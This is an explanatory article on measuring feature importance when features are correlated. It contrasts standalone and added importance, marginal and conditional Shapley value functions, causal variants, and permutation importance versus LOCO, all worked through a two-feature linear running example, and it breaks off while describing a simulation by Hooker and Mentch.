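# Marginal and conditional feature importance, and decorrelation by residuals

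## What does it mean to separate a feature's own influence from its dependence on others?

A predictive model estimates an outcome from several inputs, which machine learning calls features. For example, it might estimate the price of a house from its floor area, number of rooms and neighbourhood. Feature importance methods give each feature a number for how much it matters. People use these numbers to decide which measurements are worth collecting, or to check what a model relies on. Statisticians have worked on the same problem for decades under the name of relative importance. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, notes that the problem has a simple and unique answer when the features are uncorrelated, but that features in observational data are typically correlated.

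When features are correlated, a feature's importance score can be high or low for two unrelated reasons. One is how strongly the outcome depends on the feature itself, and the other is how much the feature overlaps with others that the outcome depends on. Most importance scores mix the two, in different proportions.

### Features, correlation and residuals

In a simple example, the outcome Y is shoe size and the features X are height and weight. Under squared error, the best prediction for a person is the average shoe size of everyone with the same height and weight. This average, as a function of the features, is the regression function, E[Y given X]. It is defined for the population, and a model fitted to a sample only approximates it. The variance of the regression function is the explained variance, which is the part of the variance in shoe size that height and weight account for, and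 the rest is noise.

Height and weight are correlated, since taller people tend to be heavier. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. Independence is a stronger condition, which requires that knowing one variable gives no information about the other. For example, a variable with a symmetric distribution around zero has no correlation with its own square, although it determines the square. Zero correlation guarantees independence only in special cases, such as jointly Gaussian variables (the bell curve in several dimensions).

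A residual is what remains of a variable after subtracting the value predicted from other variables. If people who are 1.80 m tall weigh 80 kg on average, someone of that height who weighs 85 kg has a weight residual of +5 kg. Across people, this residual is uncorrelated with height.

### The running example in numbers

The running example is a linear outcome with two features:

Y = 3X1 + X2 + noise

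The features X1 and X2 are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The noise is independent of both. The regression function is 3X1 + X2, and its variance is 3² + 1² + 2 × 3 × 1 × 0.8 = 9 + 1 + 4.8 = 14.8. The mixed term, 4.8, exists only because of the correlation. If the features were uncorrelated, the explained variance would be 10 and would split clearly into 9 for X1 and 1 for X2.

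Standalone importance is the variance that a feature explains when it is the only one available. With only X1, the best guess of X2 is 0.8X1, so the best prediction of Y is 3X1 + 0.8X1 = 3.8X1, which has variance 3.8² = 14.44. With only X2, the best prediction of Y is 2.4X2 + X2 = 3.4X2, which has variance 3.4² = 11.56. X2 alone therefore explains 78% of the variance that the two features explain together, even though its coefficient is a third of X1's.

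Added importance is what a feature explains beyond all the others. For X1 it is 14.8 − 11.56 = 3.24, and for X2 it is 14.8 − 14.44 = 0.36. The same numbers can be computed from residuals. Subtracting 0.8X2 from X1 leaves a residual with variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and 9 × 0.36 = 3.24. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) write the added importance in any linear model as the squared coefficient times the variance of the feature's residual on the others. They call the squared coefficient, here 9 for X1 and 1 for X2, the intrinsic importance. The residual variance does not depend on the outcome.

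The standalone scores sum to 26, well above 14.8. In Grömping's algebra for two features, the score of a feature used alone includes the whole mixed term plus part of the other feature's own term. X1's score is 9 + 4.8 + 0.64, and X2's is 1 + 4.8 + 5.76. The sum is 11.2 too high because it counts the 4.8 twice and includes another 6.4 that the features pick up from each other. The added scores sum to only 3.6, which is 11.2 too low. They leave out the variance that either feature could explain, because when one feature is removed, the other still explains it.

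This pattern is common but does not always hold. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two fair coin flips and an outcome that is 1 when the coins differ. Neither coin alone carries any information about the outcome, but together they determine it, so both standalone scores are zero and each added score equals the whole explained variance. A mild negative correlation can also reverse the pattern. If the correlation in the running example is −0.3 instead of 0.8, the explained variance is 8.2, the standalone scores sum to 7.3 and the added scores sum to 9.1.

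The squared coefficients, 9 and 1, measure one kind of importance, which is how much the regression function changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. Verdinelli and Wasserman lean towards treating these as the true scores and any others as errors. They speak of "correlation distortion" and worry that, because the added importance drops to zero under perfect correlation, a reader could wrongly conclude that the regression function does not depend on the feature. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, answer that the right score depends on the purpose, which seems right. For example, floor area and number of rooms overlap as predictors of a house's price. An analyst who wants each one's unique contribution should discount both for the overlap, whereas one who only wants useful predictors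 should not.

### Two meanings of "marginal"

The word "marginal" comes from tables of counts, where the totals in the margins give the distribution of one variable regardless of the others. Two quite different uses have developed from this original use.

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) defines marginal importance as the gain in performance at predicting the outcome from using one feature alone instead of a constant. This is the feature's standalone importance, which is 14.44 for X1.

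The second use is choosing what to feed a model when some of its inputs are unknown. Suppose the model is 3X1 + X2 and we know only that X1 = 1. We can fill in X2 from the cases where X1 = 1. X2 averages 0.8 in those cases, so the prediction is 3.8. Or we can fill in X2 from its overall distribution, ignoring its dependence on X1. X2 then averages 0, and the prediction is 3. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, call the second option the marginal expectation and argue that it is the right way to drop a feature.

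If we remove the dependence between the features, the averaged prediction as X1 varies is 3X1, with variance 9. If we keep it, the averaged prediction is 3.8X1, with variance 14.44. Conditional averaging therefore produces "marginal importance" in the first sense, while marginal averaging produces the squared coefficient, 9. "Marginal" is used both for a measure that includes the 0.8 and for one that excludes it.

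This confusion has contributed to published disagreements about permutation importance, the loss in accuracy when someone shuffles a feature's values. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) classes it as a marginal measure. Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025), in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*, also call their shuffling score marginal, because shuffling preserves the feature's own distribution. Ewald and colleagues conclude that such a score is unsuitable for learning whether a feature adds anything to the others. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue the opposite and partly blame the terminology. They have the better case for the regression function itself, though the matter is less clear-cut for fitted models. If X2 had a coefficient of zero in the regression function, shuffling it would change no prediction, however well X2 predicted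 Y by itself.

The term "interventional" is also ambiguous. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses it for marginal averaging and "observational" for conditional averaging. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) treats marginal, conditional and interventional distributions as distinct, since an intervention on one feature can affect others. *Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015) reviews the vocabulary of the regression literature, where, unlike in causal inference, "direct effect" can mean a feature's contribution alone and "total effect" its contribution on top of all the others.

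| Term | Meaning | Other names | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone importance | Variance explained by the feature alone | Marginal importance; "validity" (for the raw correlation) | 14.44 for X1, 11.56 for X2 |
| Added importance | Variance explained beyond all other features | Conditional importance; "usefulness"; squared semipartial correlation (as a share of the outcome's variance) | 3.24 for X1, 0.36 for X2 |
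| Squared coefficient | Response of a linear regression function to one feature, the others fixed | Intrinsic importance | 9 for X1, 1 for X2 |
| Marginal averaging | Filling in unknown features from their own distribution | Interventional; unconditional expectation | Prediction of 3 when X1 = 1 |
| Conditional averaging | Filling in unknown features from their distribution given the known ones | Observational | Prediction of 3.8 when X1 = 1 |

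From here on, "standalone" and "added" name the two scores, while "marginal" and "conditional" describe only the two ways of averaging.

### Model, data and cause

Even with the terms defined, an importance score can answer different questions. Verdinelli and Wasserman separate three, using age as the feature. The first is how important age is in the regression function, which is a question about the data-generating population. The second is how much age affected the estimate from one particular fitted model, which is a question about that model. The third is how the outcome would have changed if Mary had been five years younger, which is a causal question.

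Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, sharpen the distinction by defining four ways a feature can be irrelevant. It is irrelevant to a model if changing it never changes the output, which one can establish without any data. It is irrelevant in the data if it is independent of the outcome, either unconditionally or given the other features. It is irrelevant for prediction if leaving it out does not worsen the best achievable loss within a chosen class of models. It is causally irrelevant if setting it by intervention does not change the distribution of the outcome.

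Yasenov and Adams-Cohen point out that a score can accurately describe how much a fitted model relies on a feature and still misstate the feature's predictive value in the population. Suppose one analyst fits 3X1 + X2 to the running example and another fits 3.8X1 to avoid measuring X2. The second model explains 14.44 of the variance instead of 14.8, a loss of 0.36, or about 2.4%. X2 has no importance in that model, but its standalone importance in the population is still 11.56.

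A feature's causal effect is harder to determine, because the same data can fit several causal structures. If X1 drives X2, raising X1 by one unit raises Y by 3 directly and by another 0.8 through X2, so its effect is 3.8. If X2 drives X1 instead, the effect of X1 is 3 and that of X2 is 3.4, of which 1 is direct and 2.4 comes through X1. If some third variable drives both, the effects are 3 and 1. No importance score computed from X1, X2 and Y can show which of these cases holds. Grömping's 2007 article gives a starker example with three features, in which X1 has a coefficient of zero. The same regression is implied by a causal diagram in which X1 has no influence on the outcome and by one in which all of its influence runs through the other two features.

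Khan and colleagues derive a causal interpretation of their shuffling score, but only under strong conditions. Every value of the feature must be possible at every value of the other variables, and once those variables are known, the feature's value must be unrelated to how the outcome would respond to it. Janzing and colleagues also use causal language, but only for the effect of an algorithm's inputs on its output. They explicitly exclude causes outside the computer.

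### Two answers for an irrelevant feature

If the running example is changed to Y = 3X1 + noise, with the correlation still at 0.8, X2 has a coefficient of 0 and an added importance of 0. Its standalone importance is still 2.4² = 5.76, out of an explained variance of 9. Whether X2 counts as important therefore depends on which measure is used.

*Conditional and Marginal Importance*, a manual page for SAS's random-forest software, gives an example with the same structure and both answers to whether the feature is important. The feature is unimportant in the sense that it does not appear in the formula that generates the outcome, but important in the sense that observing it gives you information about the outcome.

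Reyero Lobo and colleagues answer no. They propose as a minimal axiom that a feature should score zero exactly when it carries no information about the outcome beyond the other features, and they regard any other rule as a source of false discoveries. That is a serious concern for a scientist looking for the variables that matter. But X2 may be good enough for a clinic that can afford only one measurement, and Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend the standalone score for such cases, where a cheap measurement has to serve as a proxy. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, add the case of genes that are active together. If several of them reflect one biological signal, an analyst who wants to know where the signal shows up may legitimately credit them all.

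Chen and colleagues used health-survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They deliberately left out body mass index. They then computed Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all orders in which the features could enter. Body mass index received no credit with marginal averaging but some with conditional averaging, although it was not an input to the model. The conditional result is clearly wrong as a description of the model, but it can be useful as a warning, because the same effect can reveal that a model is indirectly using a deliberately excluded sensitive attribute through correlated features.

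## How should one prediction be divided among correlated features?

Standalone and added importance describe a feature across a whole population, but people often want to explain a single case, such as the price a model predicted for one house. In the running example, the model predicts 3 + 1 = 4 for a case with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 (lower-case letters stand for the values in one case), while the average prediction is 0. An explanation has to divide that difference of 4 between the two features.

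The usual tool is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates it with a parliament of 100 seats. Parties A and B hold 49 seats each, party C holds 2, and a vote passes with a simple majority. No party can win alone, but any two can. If the parties join a vote one at a time in random order, the second to join always turns a defeat into a win. Each party comes second in a third of the orders, so all three, including C, get a Shapley value of 1/3.

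In general, let v(S) be what a set S of players achieves without the others. A player's Shapley value is the average, over all orders, of what the player adds to those who came before. Grouping the orders by the set S that comes before player i gives

φi = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of players and |S| the number in S. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

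- The shares add up to the total.
- Players who add the same amount to every set get equal shares.
- A player who adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- If two games are added together, so are the shares.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

To explain a prediction, we treat the features as the players and let v(S) be the prediction when only the features in S are known. Marginal and conditional averaging fill in the other features differently, so they give two different value functions:

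Marginal: v(S) = E[f(xS, XR)]

Conditional: v(S) = E[f(xS, XR) given XS = xS]

Here f is the model and R is the set of features outside S. Marginal averaging draws the features in R together, so it keeps the dependence among them and cuts only their dependence on the known features. For the case (1, 1), the two functions take these values:

| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
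| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 = 1 | 3 | 3.8 |
| x2 = 1 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

With marginal averaging, x1 adds 3 and x2 adds 1 in either order, so the credits are 3 and 1. With conditional averaging, the order matters. x1 adds 3.8 if it comes first and 4 − 3.4 = 0.6 if it comes second, which averages to 2.2. x2 adds 3.4 if it comes first and 4 − 3.8 = 0.2 if it comes second, which averages to 1.8.

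Both pairs add up to 4 and meet Shapley's four conditions, so the credit for x2 depends on the value function. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy of methods for explaining single predictions, call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based methods. They note that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, had already noted that people justify these scores by Shapley's uniqueness theorem, although the theorem does not determine which value function to use.

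For a linear model with two standardised features, Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional credit in closed form. With coefficients b1 and b2 and correlation r, the credit for x1 is

b1x1 + (r/2)(b2x1 − b1x2)

The first term is the marginal credit. The second is a transfer between the features, which in the case (1, 1) moves 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 from x1 to x2. The transfer can also move the credits further apart. In the unusual case (1, −1), the marginal credits are 3 and −1 and the conditional credits are 4.6 and −2.6, because each value counts partly as evidence about the other feature and the two pieces of evidence point in opposite directions.

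### Credit for a feature the model ignores

The dispute is easiest to see when the model does not use x2. Suppose the model is 3x1, so the prediction for (1, 1) is 3. If we know only that x2 = 1, we expect x1 to be 0.8 and the prediction to be 2.4. With conditional averaging, x2 therefore adds 2.4 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 1.2, and x1 gets the other 1.8. Marginal averaging gives 3 to x1 and 0 to x2.

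Janzing and colleagues regard the 1.2 as a mistake because they are concerned only with how a program's inputs affect its output. Changing the number entered for x2 doesn't change the number entered for x1, and marginal averaging computes the expected output after someone sets some of these numbers by hand. They mainly criticize the theory behind SHAP, a widely used software package by Lundberg and Lee. That theory defined the scores by conditional averaging, while the software used marginal averaging as a convenient approximation. They argue that the approximation was the right quantity and that researchers who tried to "improve" it made it worse.

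They also tested linear models of simulated data and smartphone sensor data, comparing both kinds of Shapley value with what they treated as the known true contribution, the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Marginal averaging came closer, but in a linear model that contribution is exactly the marginal Shapley value. Using it as the standard meant assuming that marginal averaging was correct, so the experiments add little to the argument.

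Sundararajan and Najmi argue from a rule they call Dummy, which requires zero credit for any feature that never changes the model's output. They fitted a sparse linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional averaging also gave credit to the other seven. An auditor checking whether a model ignores a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude from such a score that the model uses it.

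This does not contradict Shapley's condition that a player who adds nothing gets no credit. That condition applies to the value function v, and x2 changes the conditional v even though it never changes the model f. This difference between v and f produces other odd results. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the model 100x + y with three equally likely cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The output rises with y, but when y goes from 0 to 1 at x = 1, y's conditional credit falls from about 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so knowing that y = 0 raises the expected prediction.

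Conditional credit also depends on which features the analyst lists. For the model 3x1, x1 gets all 3 if it is listed alone and 1.8 if x2 is also listed. Chen and colleagues observed this in their mortality model, where listing body mass index, which the model did not use, lowered the relative importance of the features it used. An analyst could dilute the credit further by adding more correlated variables.

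The credit of 1.2 for x2 is reasonable if we reinterpret it as a measure of the information x2 carries about the outcome. A feature can carry such information without being an input to the model. If f is the regression function, averaging it over the unknown features, conditional on the known ones, gives the best possible prediction of the outcome from the known features. Someone who learns only that x2 = 1 should therefore predict 2.4 instead of 0.

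Rozenfeld rejects conditional averaging. With two features, the conditional credits are the average of the credits under two causal assumptions, that X1 drives X2 and that X2 drives X1. Rozenfeld concludes that the method treats correlation as causation in both directions at once. This is a serious objection to reading the credits as causal effects, but a weaker one to the informational reading, which is not about causes. Janzing and colleagues have the better argument on the narrower question of what a program does with its inputs.

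### Staying on realistic inputs

The main case against marginal averaging is that it evaluates the model on inputs that hardly ever occur. In the running example, when X1 = 1, X2 has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so it falls below −1 about once in 740 cases. Marginal averaging pairs x1 = 1 with such values about 16% of the time. Rozenfeld, who nevertheless prefers marginal averaging, gives the example of age and possession of a driving licence, where the method can produce a licensed driver under 16.

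Marginal averaging can evaluate a model on implausible combinations of features. This is harmless for a linear model, because the same formula applies everywhere. A flexible model may behave arbitrarily where it had no training data, and its explanation then reflects that behaviour. The next section discusses this problem, called extrapolation. For this reason Aas, Jullum and Løland, and separately Frye and colleagues, advocate conditional averaging. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate the difference between marginal and conditional averaging with weight and body mass index. For a known weight, conditional averaging uses only values of body mass index that are plausible at that weight.

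The drawback is having to estimate how the features depend on each other. The simplest approach is to average over past cases that match the known values exactly, but few cases will match a value as precise as a height of 5.879 feet. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value in a case is unique in the data, this approach gives every feature the same share of the credit, whatever the model is. Knowing any one feature already singles out the case, so whichever feature comes first in an order gets all the credit, and averaging over orders makes the shares equal. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this.

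Better estimates need further assumptions or further models. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe the main options:

- Aas and colleagues assume a Gaussian distribution or a close relative of it, or give more weight to past cases that resemble the one in question.
- Frye and colleagues train one model to generate plausible values for the missing features, or train another to reproduce the original predictions when some inputs are missing.

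Chen, Covert and colleagues find the trained models more promising, but warn that any such estimate is hard to check, because the true conditional averages are unknown outside simple artificial examples. Marginal averaging needs only a sample of past cases.

Instead of either kind of averaging, Sundararajan and Najmi favour filling in missing values from one chosen reference case. They prove that this is the only method that meets their list of axioms, which includes Dummy. For a rejected loan applicant, the reference could share the applicant's age, so that the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. However, the choice of reference strongly affects the result, and inputs that mix values from the two cases can still be unrealistic. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise that weakens the Dummy rule.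 A feature must get zero only if neither the model nor the probability density of the data changes with it. In the running example the density does change with x2, so x2 could get some credit even in the model 3x1. The shares also no longer add up to a difference in predictions, because the method divides predictions multiplied by densities.

Researchers have not settled on one convention. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional values as standard and leaves marginal ones aside. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, also use conditional values but describe marginal values as more common.

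### Letting the purpose decide

Chen and colleagues argue that neither marginal nor conditional averaging is right in general. They call marginal averaging "true to the model" and conditional averaging "true to the data", and illustrate each with one experiment.

In the first, they trained a logistic regression (a linear model of the log odds) on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict whether a loan applicant would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features once by marginal Shapley values and once by conditional ones. They then set the top-ranked features to their average values one at a time, up to ten, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much more with the marginal ranking, because some of the top features in the conditional ranking had little or no effect on the model's predictions.

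This result follows almost directly from the design, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the amount by which the output changes when someone sets that feature to its average. The experiment still shows what a rejected applicant would lose by following the conditional ranking, but not what would happen if the applicant changed something in real life and other features changed with it.

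In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only some of the genes in a correlated group. They then ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, once using marginal values and once using conditional values. At every position in the list, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 true genes than the marginal one.

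Conditional averaging's advantage seems to come from the lasso's errors. If the lasso keeps the wrong gene from a correlated group, marginal averaging gives the right one no credit, while conditional averaging gives it a share. With the true formula in place of the lasso, marginal averaging would have credited exactly the 40 genes, while conditional averaging would also have credited their neighbours. So the experiment supports using conditional averaging to compensate for a sparse model, which is a narrower claim than that it is true to the data.

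Chen and colleagues also compensated by keeping marginal averaging but replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that tends to spread weight across correlated features. This worked about as well as the lasso with conditional averaging. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas calculating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. They also suggest rewriting a model in terms of independent underlying factors, since the two kinds of averaging would then agree.

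### Crediting the source of an indirect effect

Neither kind of averaging uses knowledge of which feature influences which. If X1 influences X2, part of X2's contribution originates in X1, and an analyst may want to credit that part to X1.

Frye and colleagues proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which use conditional averaging but keep only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If X1 drives X2, only the order X1 then X2 remains, and the credits in the case (1, 1) are 3.8 and 0.2. Van de Wiel and colleagues derive the general formulas for a two-feature linear model. The first feature gets its direct effect plus its indirect effect through the second. The second gets its coefficient times the difference between its value and the value predicted from the first, here 1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2. That difference is X2's residual on X1, so in this example, choosing a causal order amounts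 to residualising the later feature.

Causal Shapley values, from Heskes and colleagues, change the value function instead. The new value function is the average prediction if someone intervened to set the known features, given a causal graph, which is a diagram of what influences what. If X1 drives X2, the value function is 3.8 for x1 alone, which includes the indirect effect through X2, and 1 for x2 alone, because setting X2 does not change X1. Averaging over both orders gives credits of 3.4 for x1 and 0.6 for x2. The table lists the possible answers for the same model and case.

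| Method | Credit for x1 | Credit for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 3 | 1 |
| Conditional | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Asymmetric, X1 drives X2 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Asymmetric, X2 drives X1 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Causal, X1 drives X2 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Causal, X2 drives X1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Causal, a third variable drives both | 3 | 1 |

Chen, Covert and colleagues object that in the vast majority of applications nobody knows the causal graph. Asymmetric values need only a partial order, which is why Van de Wiel and colleagues chose them. They wanted to measure how much genes matter for predicting the course of a disease when the model also includes the current disease state. They were willing to assume that genes influence the disease state, but not to specify how either relates to age or sex. They also argue that an order makes sense only with conditional averaging. With marginal averaging in the running example,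 x1 adds 3 and x2 adds 1 in either order, so restricting the orders does not change their values.

They first simulated an outcome that depended linearly on one gene and on the square of the disease state, with the gene driving the disease state (their correlation was about 0.82). Two background variables completed the data, one with its own effect on the outcome and one that was only correlated with the disease state. The fitted model explained 88% of the outcome's variance in test data, and they divided this figure in three ways. (A later section covers Shapley shares of explained variance.)

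| Feature | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Disease state | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Background variable with its own effect | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Background variable without one | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The gene's share rises from a sixth of the disease state's share to almost twice the disease state's share, although the model and the data do not change.

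Van de Wiel and colleagues then predicted relapse-free survival in 845 patients with colorectal cancer from the activity of 500 genes, summaries of that activity, tumour stage and three background variables. They measured accuracy by the C-index, which is roughly the share of patient pairs that the model ranks in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. Their best model, a random forest, scored 0.754, and 0.731 when refitted without any genetic information, so by that comparison the genes add only 0.023. The conditional Shapley share of the genes was 0.130 when features could be added in any order and 0.173 when genes had to be added before tumour stage. That restriction lowered the share of tumour stage from 0.091 to 0.062.

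The increase from 0.130 to 0.173 results from assuming that genes come first, so it is not evidence for that assumption. The estimates also depend on how well ten summary components represent the 500 genes' ties to the other features. Those components captured about half of the variation in the genes. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against reading the shares as causal effects without further assumptions.

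Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, assign credit to the links between features. They object that asymmetric values always add a cause before its effects, so the cause never gets credit for what the two achieve together. Their method, DAG-SHAP, treats each arrow in the causal graph as a player and gives each feature the total credit from its outgoing arrows. In the running example with X1 driving X2, this again gives 3.8 and 0.2, because a linear model has no joint effects to share. Their own example has the outcome max(X1, X2), where X2 equals X1 plus an independent amount between 0 and 1. For the case (1, 2), compared with a baseline of (0, 0), causal Shapley values over all orders give 0.75 to X1 and 1.25 to X2. DAG-SHAP gives 1.5 and 0.5, because it credits X1 with the part of X2 that came from X1.

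Calculations over feature orders become very slow with many features. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) avoids them by adapting integrated gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a baseline to the case in question. In the adapted method, the path follows the causal graph, and each feature's direct effect is separated from its indirect ones. On simulated data with known causal effects, the method matched the accuracy of causal Shapley values and cut the running time from hours to minutes. On simulated gene data, it was the most accurate at finding the regulator genes that drove the simulation. A regulator that the model does not use can still get credit if it influences a gene that the model does use. This breaks the Dummy rule, but the credit follows a causal link that the analyst has specified, whereas conditional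 averaging would give credit for any correlation.

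## How is a feature's importance to a whole model measured when features are correlated?

Shapley values divide up a single prediction. To score a feature for a whole model, analysts usually remove the feature's information and measure how much the model's average error grows. Permutation importance shuffles the feature's values, conditional permutation redraws them so that they still fit the other features, and LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out) refits the model without the feature. These measures agree up to a factor of two when the features are independent. Correlation can make them rank the features differently, and it also makes permutation importance depend on how the model behaves at inputs unlike any in its training data.

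### Shuffling, redrawing and refitting

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. It needs only one fitted model f and a set of test cases. The analyst records the model's average squared error, shuffles one feature's values across the cases while leaving the other columns alone, and records the error again. The score is the increase. For X1 in the running example it is

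E[(Y − f(X1′, X2))²] − E[(Y − f(X1, X2))²]

where X1′ is the value of X1 from another case, chosen at random.

Conditional permutation uses the same formula but draws X1′ from the distribution of X1 given the case's own X2. The new value contains no information about Y beyond what is in X2, but the pair is still realistic. Strobl and colleagues proposed this in 2008 for random forests, to remedy the problems caused by shuffling correlated features.

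LOCO removes X1 from the data, fits a new model g to the remaining features and compares the errors of the two models:

E[(Y − g(X2))²] − E[(Y − f(X1, X2))²]

Suppose f is the regression function, 3X1 + X2. Shuffling X1 changes the prediction by three times the difference between two independent values of X1. Each value has variance 1, so the squared difference averages 2, and the error rises by 9 × 2 = 18. Shuffling X2 raises it by 2. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove that for a linear model fitted by least squares, the score is twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, regardless of how the features are correlated.

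The 18 is more than the explained variance of 14.8, so with X1 shuffled, the model does worse than always guessing the mean outcome. This happens because the model still multiplies a wrong value of X1 by 3. Setting X1 to its mean in every case would raise the error by only 9.

Redrawing changes X1 by less. Once we know X2, X1 has a variance of only 0.36, so the squared difference between two independent draws averages 0.72. Redrawing X1 raises the error by 9 × 0.72 = 6.48, and redrawing X2 raises it by 0.72. LOCO gives the features' added importances, which are 3.24 for X1 and 0.36 for X2.

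All three measures score X1 nine times as high as X2, because each feature is equally predictable from the other. The rankings can differ once some features are more predictable than others. Suppose we add 2X3 to the outcome, where X3 has variance 1 and is independent of the other two features:

| Measure | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 18 | 2 | 8 |
| Conditional permutation | 6.48 | 0.72 | 8 |
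| LOCO | 3.24 | 0.36 | 4 |

X1 now ranks first by permutation importance, but X3 ranks first by conditional permutation and LOCO.

### Why LOCO is half the conditional score

In the table, each LOCO score is exactly half the conditional permutation score. This holds for any regression function under squared error, linear or not, and Du and colleagues give a short proof:

1. Fix the values of all features except X1. Among the cases that share these values, the regression function still varies because X1 varies. Call its variance there V.
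2. Without X1, the best prediction for these cases is the average of the regression function over them. Its squared error exceeds the noise by V, so LOCO is the average of V over all cases.
3. Redrawing X1 replaces the regression function's value with a second, independent draw from the same distribution. Two independent draws from a distribution with variance V differ by a squared average of 2V. The noise adds the same amount to the error before and after, so it cancels, and the conditional score is the average of 2V.

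Some definitions of conditional permutation include the factor of ½, which makes the two scores equal. Researchers who study the sensitivity of simulations call the average of V the total Sobol index. The proof assumes squared error and the true regression function. With other losses the two scores can differ, and with fitted models both contain estimation errors.

V is zero whenever the other features determine X1, even if they are uncorrelated with it. Du and colleagues give the example of X1 = U² and X2 = U, where U has a symmetric distribution. X1 scores zero however large its coefficient is, because U determines U². X2 has a positive score if its coefficient is not zero, because U² does not determine the sign of U.

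Near-duplicate features can both score close to zero. Hooker and Mentch address this by removing or shuffling such pairs together and refitting the model. In the running example, removing both features raises the error by 14.8.

### Correlation in linear models

Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, derive how the scores change as the features of a linear model become more correlated. They build each feature from its own independent source plus Δ times the source of every other feature. They also take the square root of each score, which puts it on the scale of the coefficients:

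Permutation importance: coefficient × √(2 × variance of the feature)

LOCO: coefficient × (1 − Δ) × √(1 + c)

Here c is the fraction of the removed feature's coefficient that each remaining feature takes over when the model is refitted. With two features, Δ = 0.5 produces the running example's correlation of 0.8, so Δ is not itself the correlation. Bladen and colleagues conjectured the formula for c and checked it by simulation, but it also follows from ordinary regression algebra, because c is the coefficient of each remaining feature in a regression that predicts the removed one.

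The simulations used 3 to 12 features and 20 to 2,000 cases. In linear models, LOCO fell almost in a straight line as Δ rose. Permutation importance rose, but only because a larger Δ also increased the features' variance. LOCO was proportional to the t-statistic, the usual measure of how clearly a coefficient differs from zero. LOCO was too high when there were few cases and many features, but a standard correction for sample size removed this error.

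Bladen and colleagues repeated the simulations with random forests and found similar trends, but the results matched the linear theory less closely. LOCO tended to be lower than the formula's value at small Δ and higher at large Δ. Other experiments with flexible models have found much larger departures from the theory, especially for permutation importance.

### Predictions where there are no data

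Shuffling shares the main drawback of marginal averaging, which is that the model has to extrapolate to unrealistic cases. Altmann's chapter *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, from an online textbook, gives an example from bike-rental records, where shuffling the day of the week turns an ordinary Wednesday into a non-working day. The model's error on such cases counts toward the importance score.

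Hooker and Mentch measured the consequences in a simulation. (A later version of their paper, with Zhou added as an author, is called *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.) The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the other five had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Only the first two features depended on each other. Hooker and Mentch fitted a linear model, a random forest and a small neural network to 2,000 simulated cases, ranked the features by permutation importance and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations.

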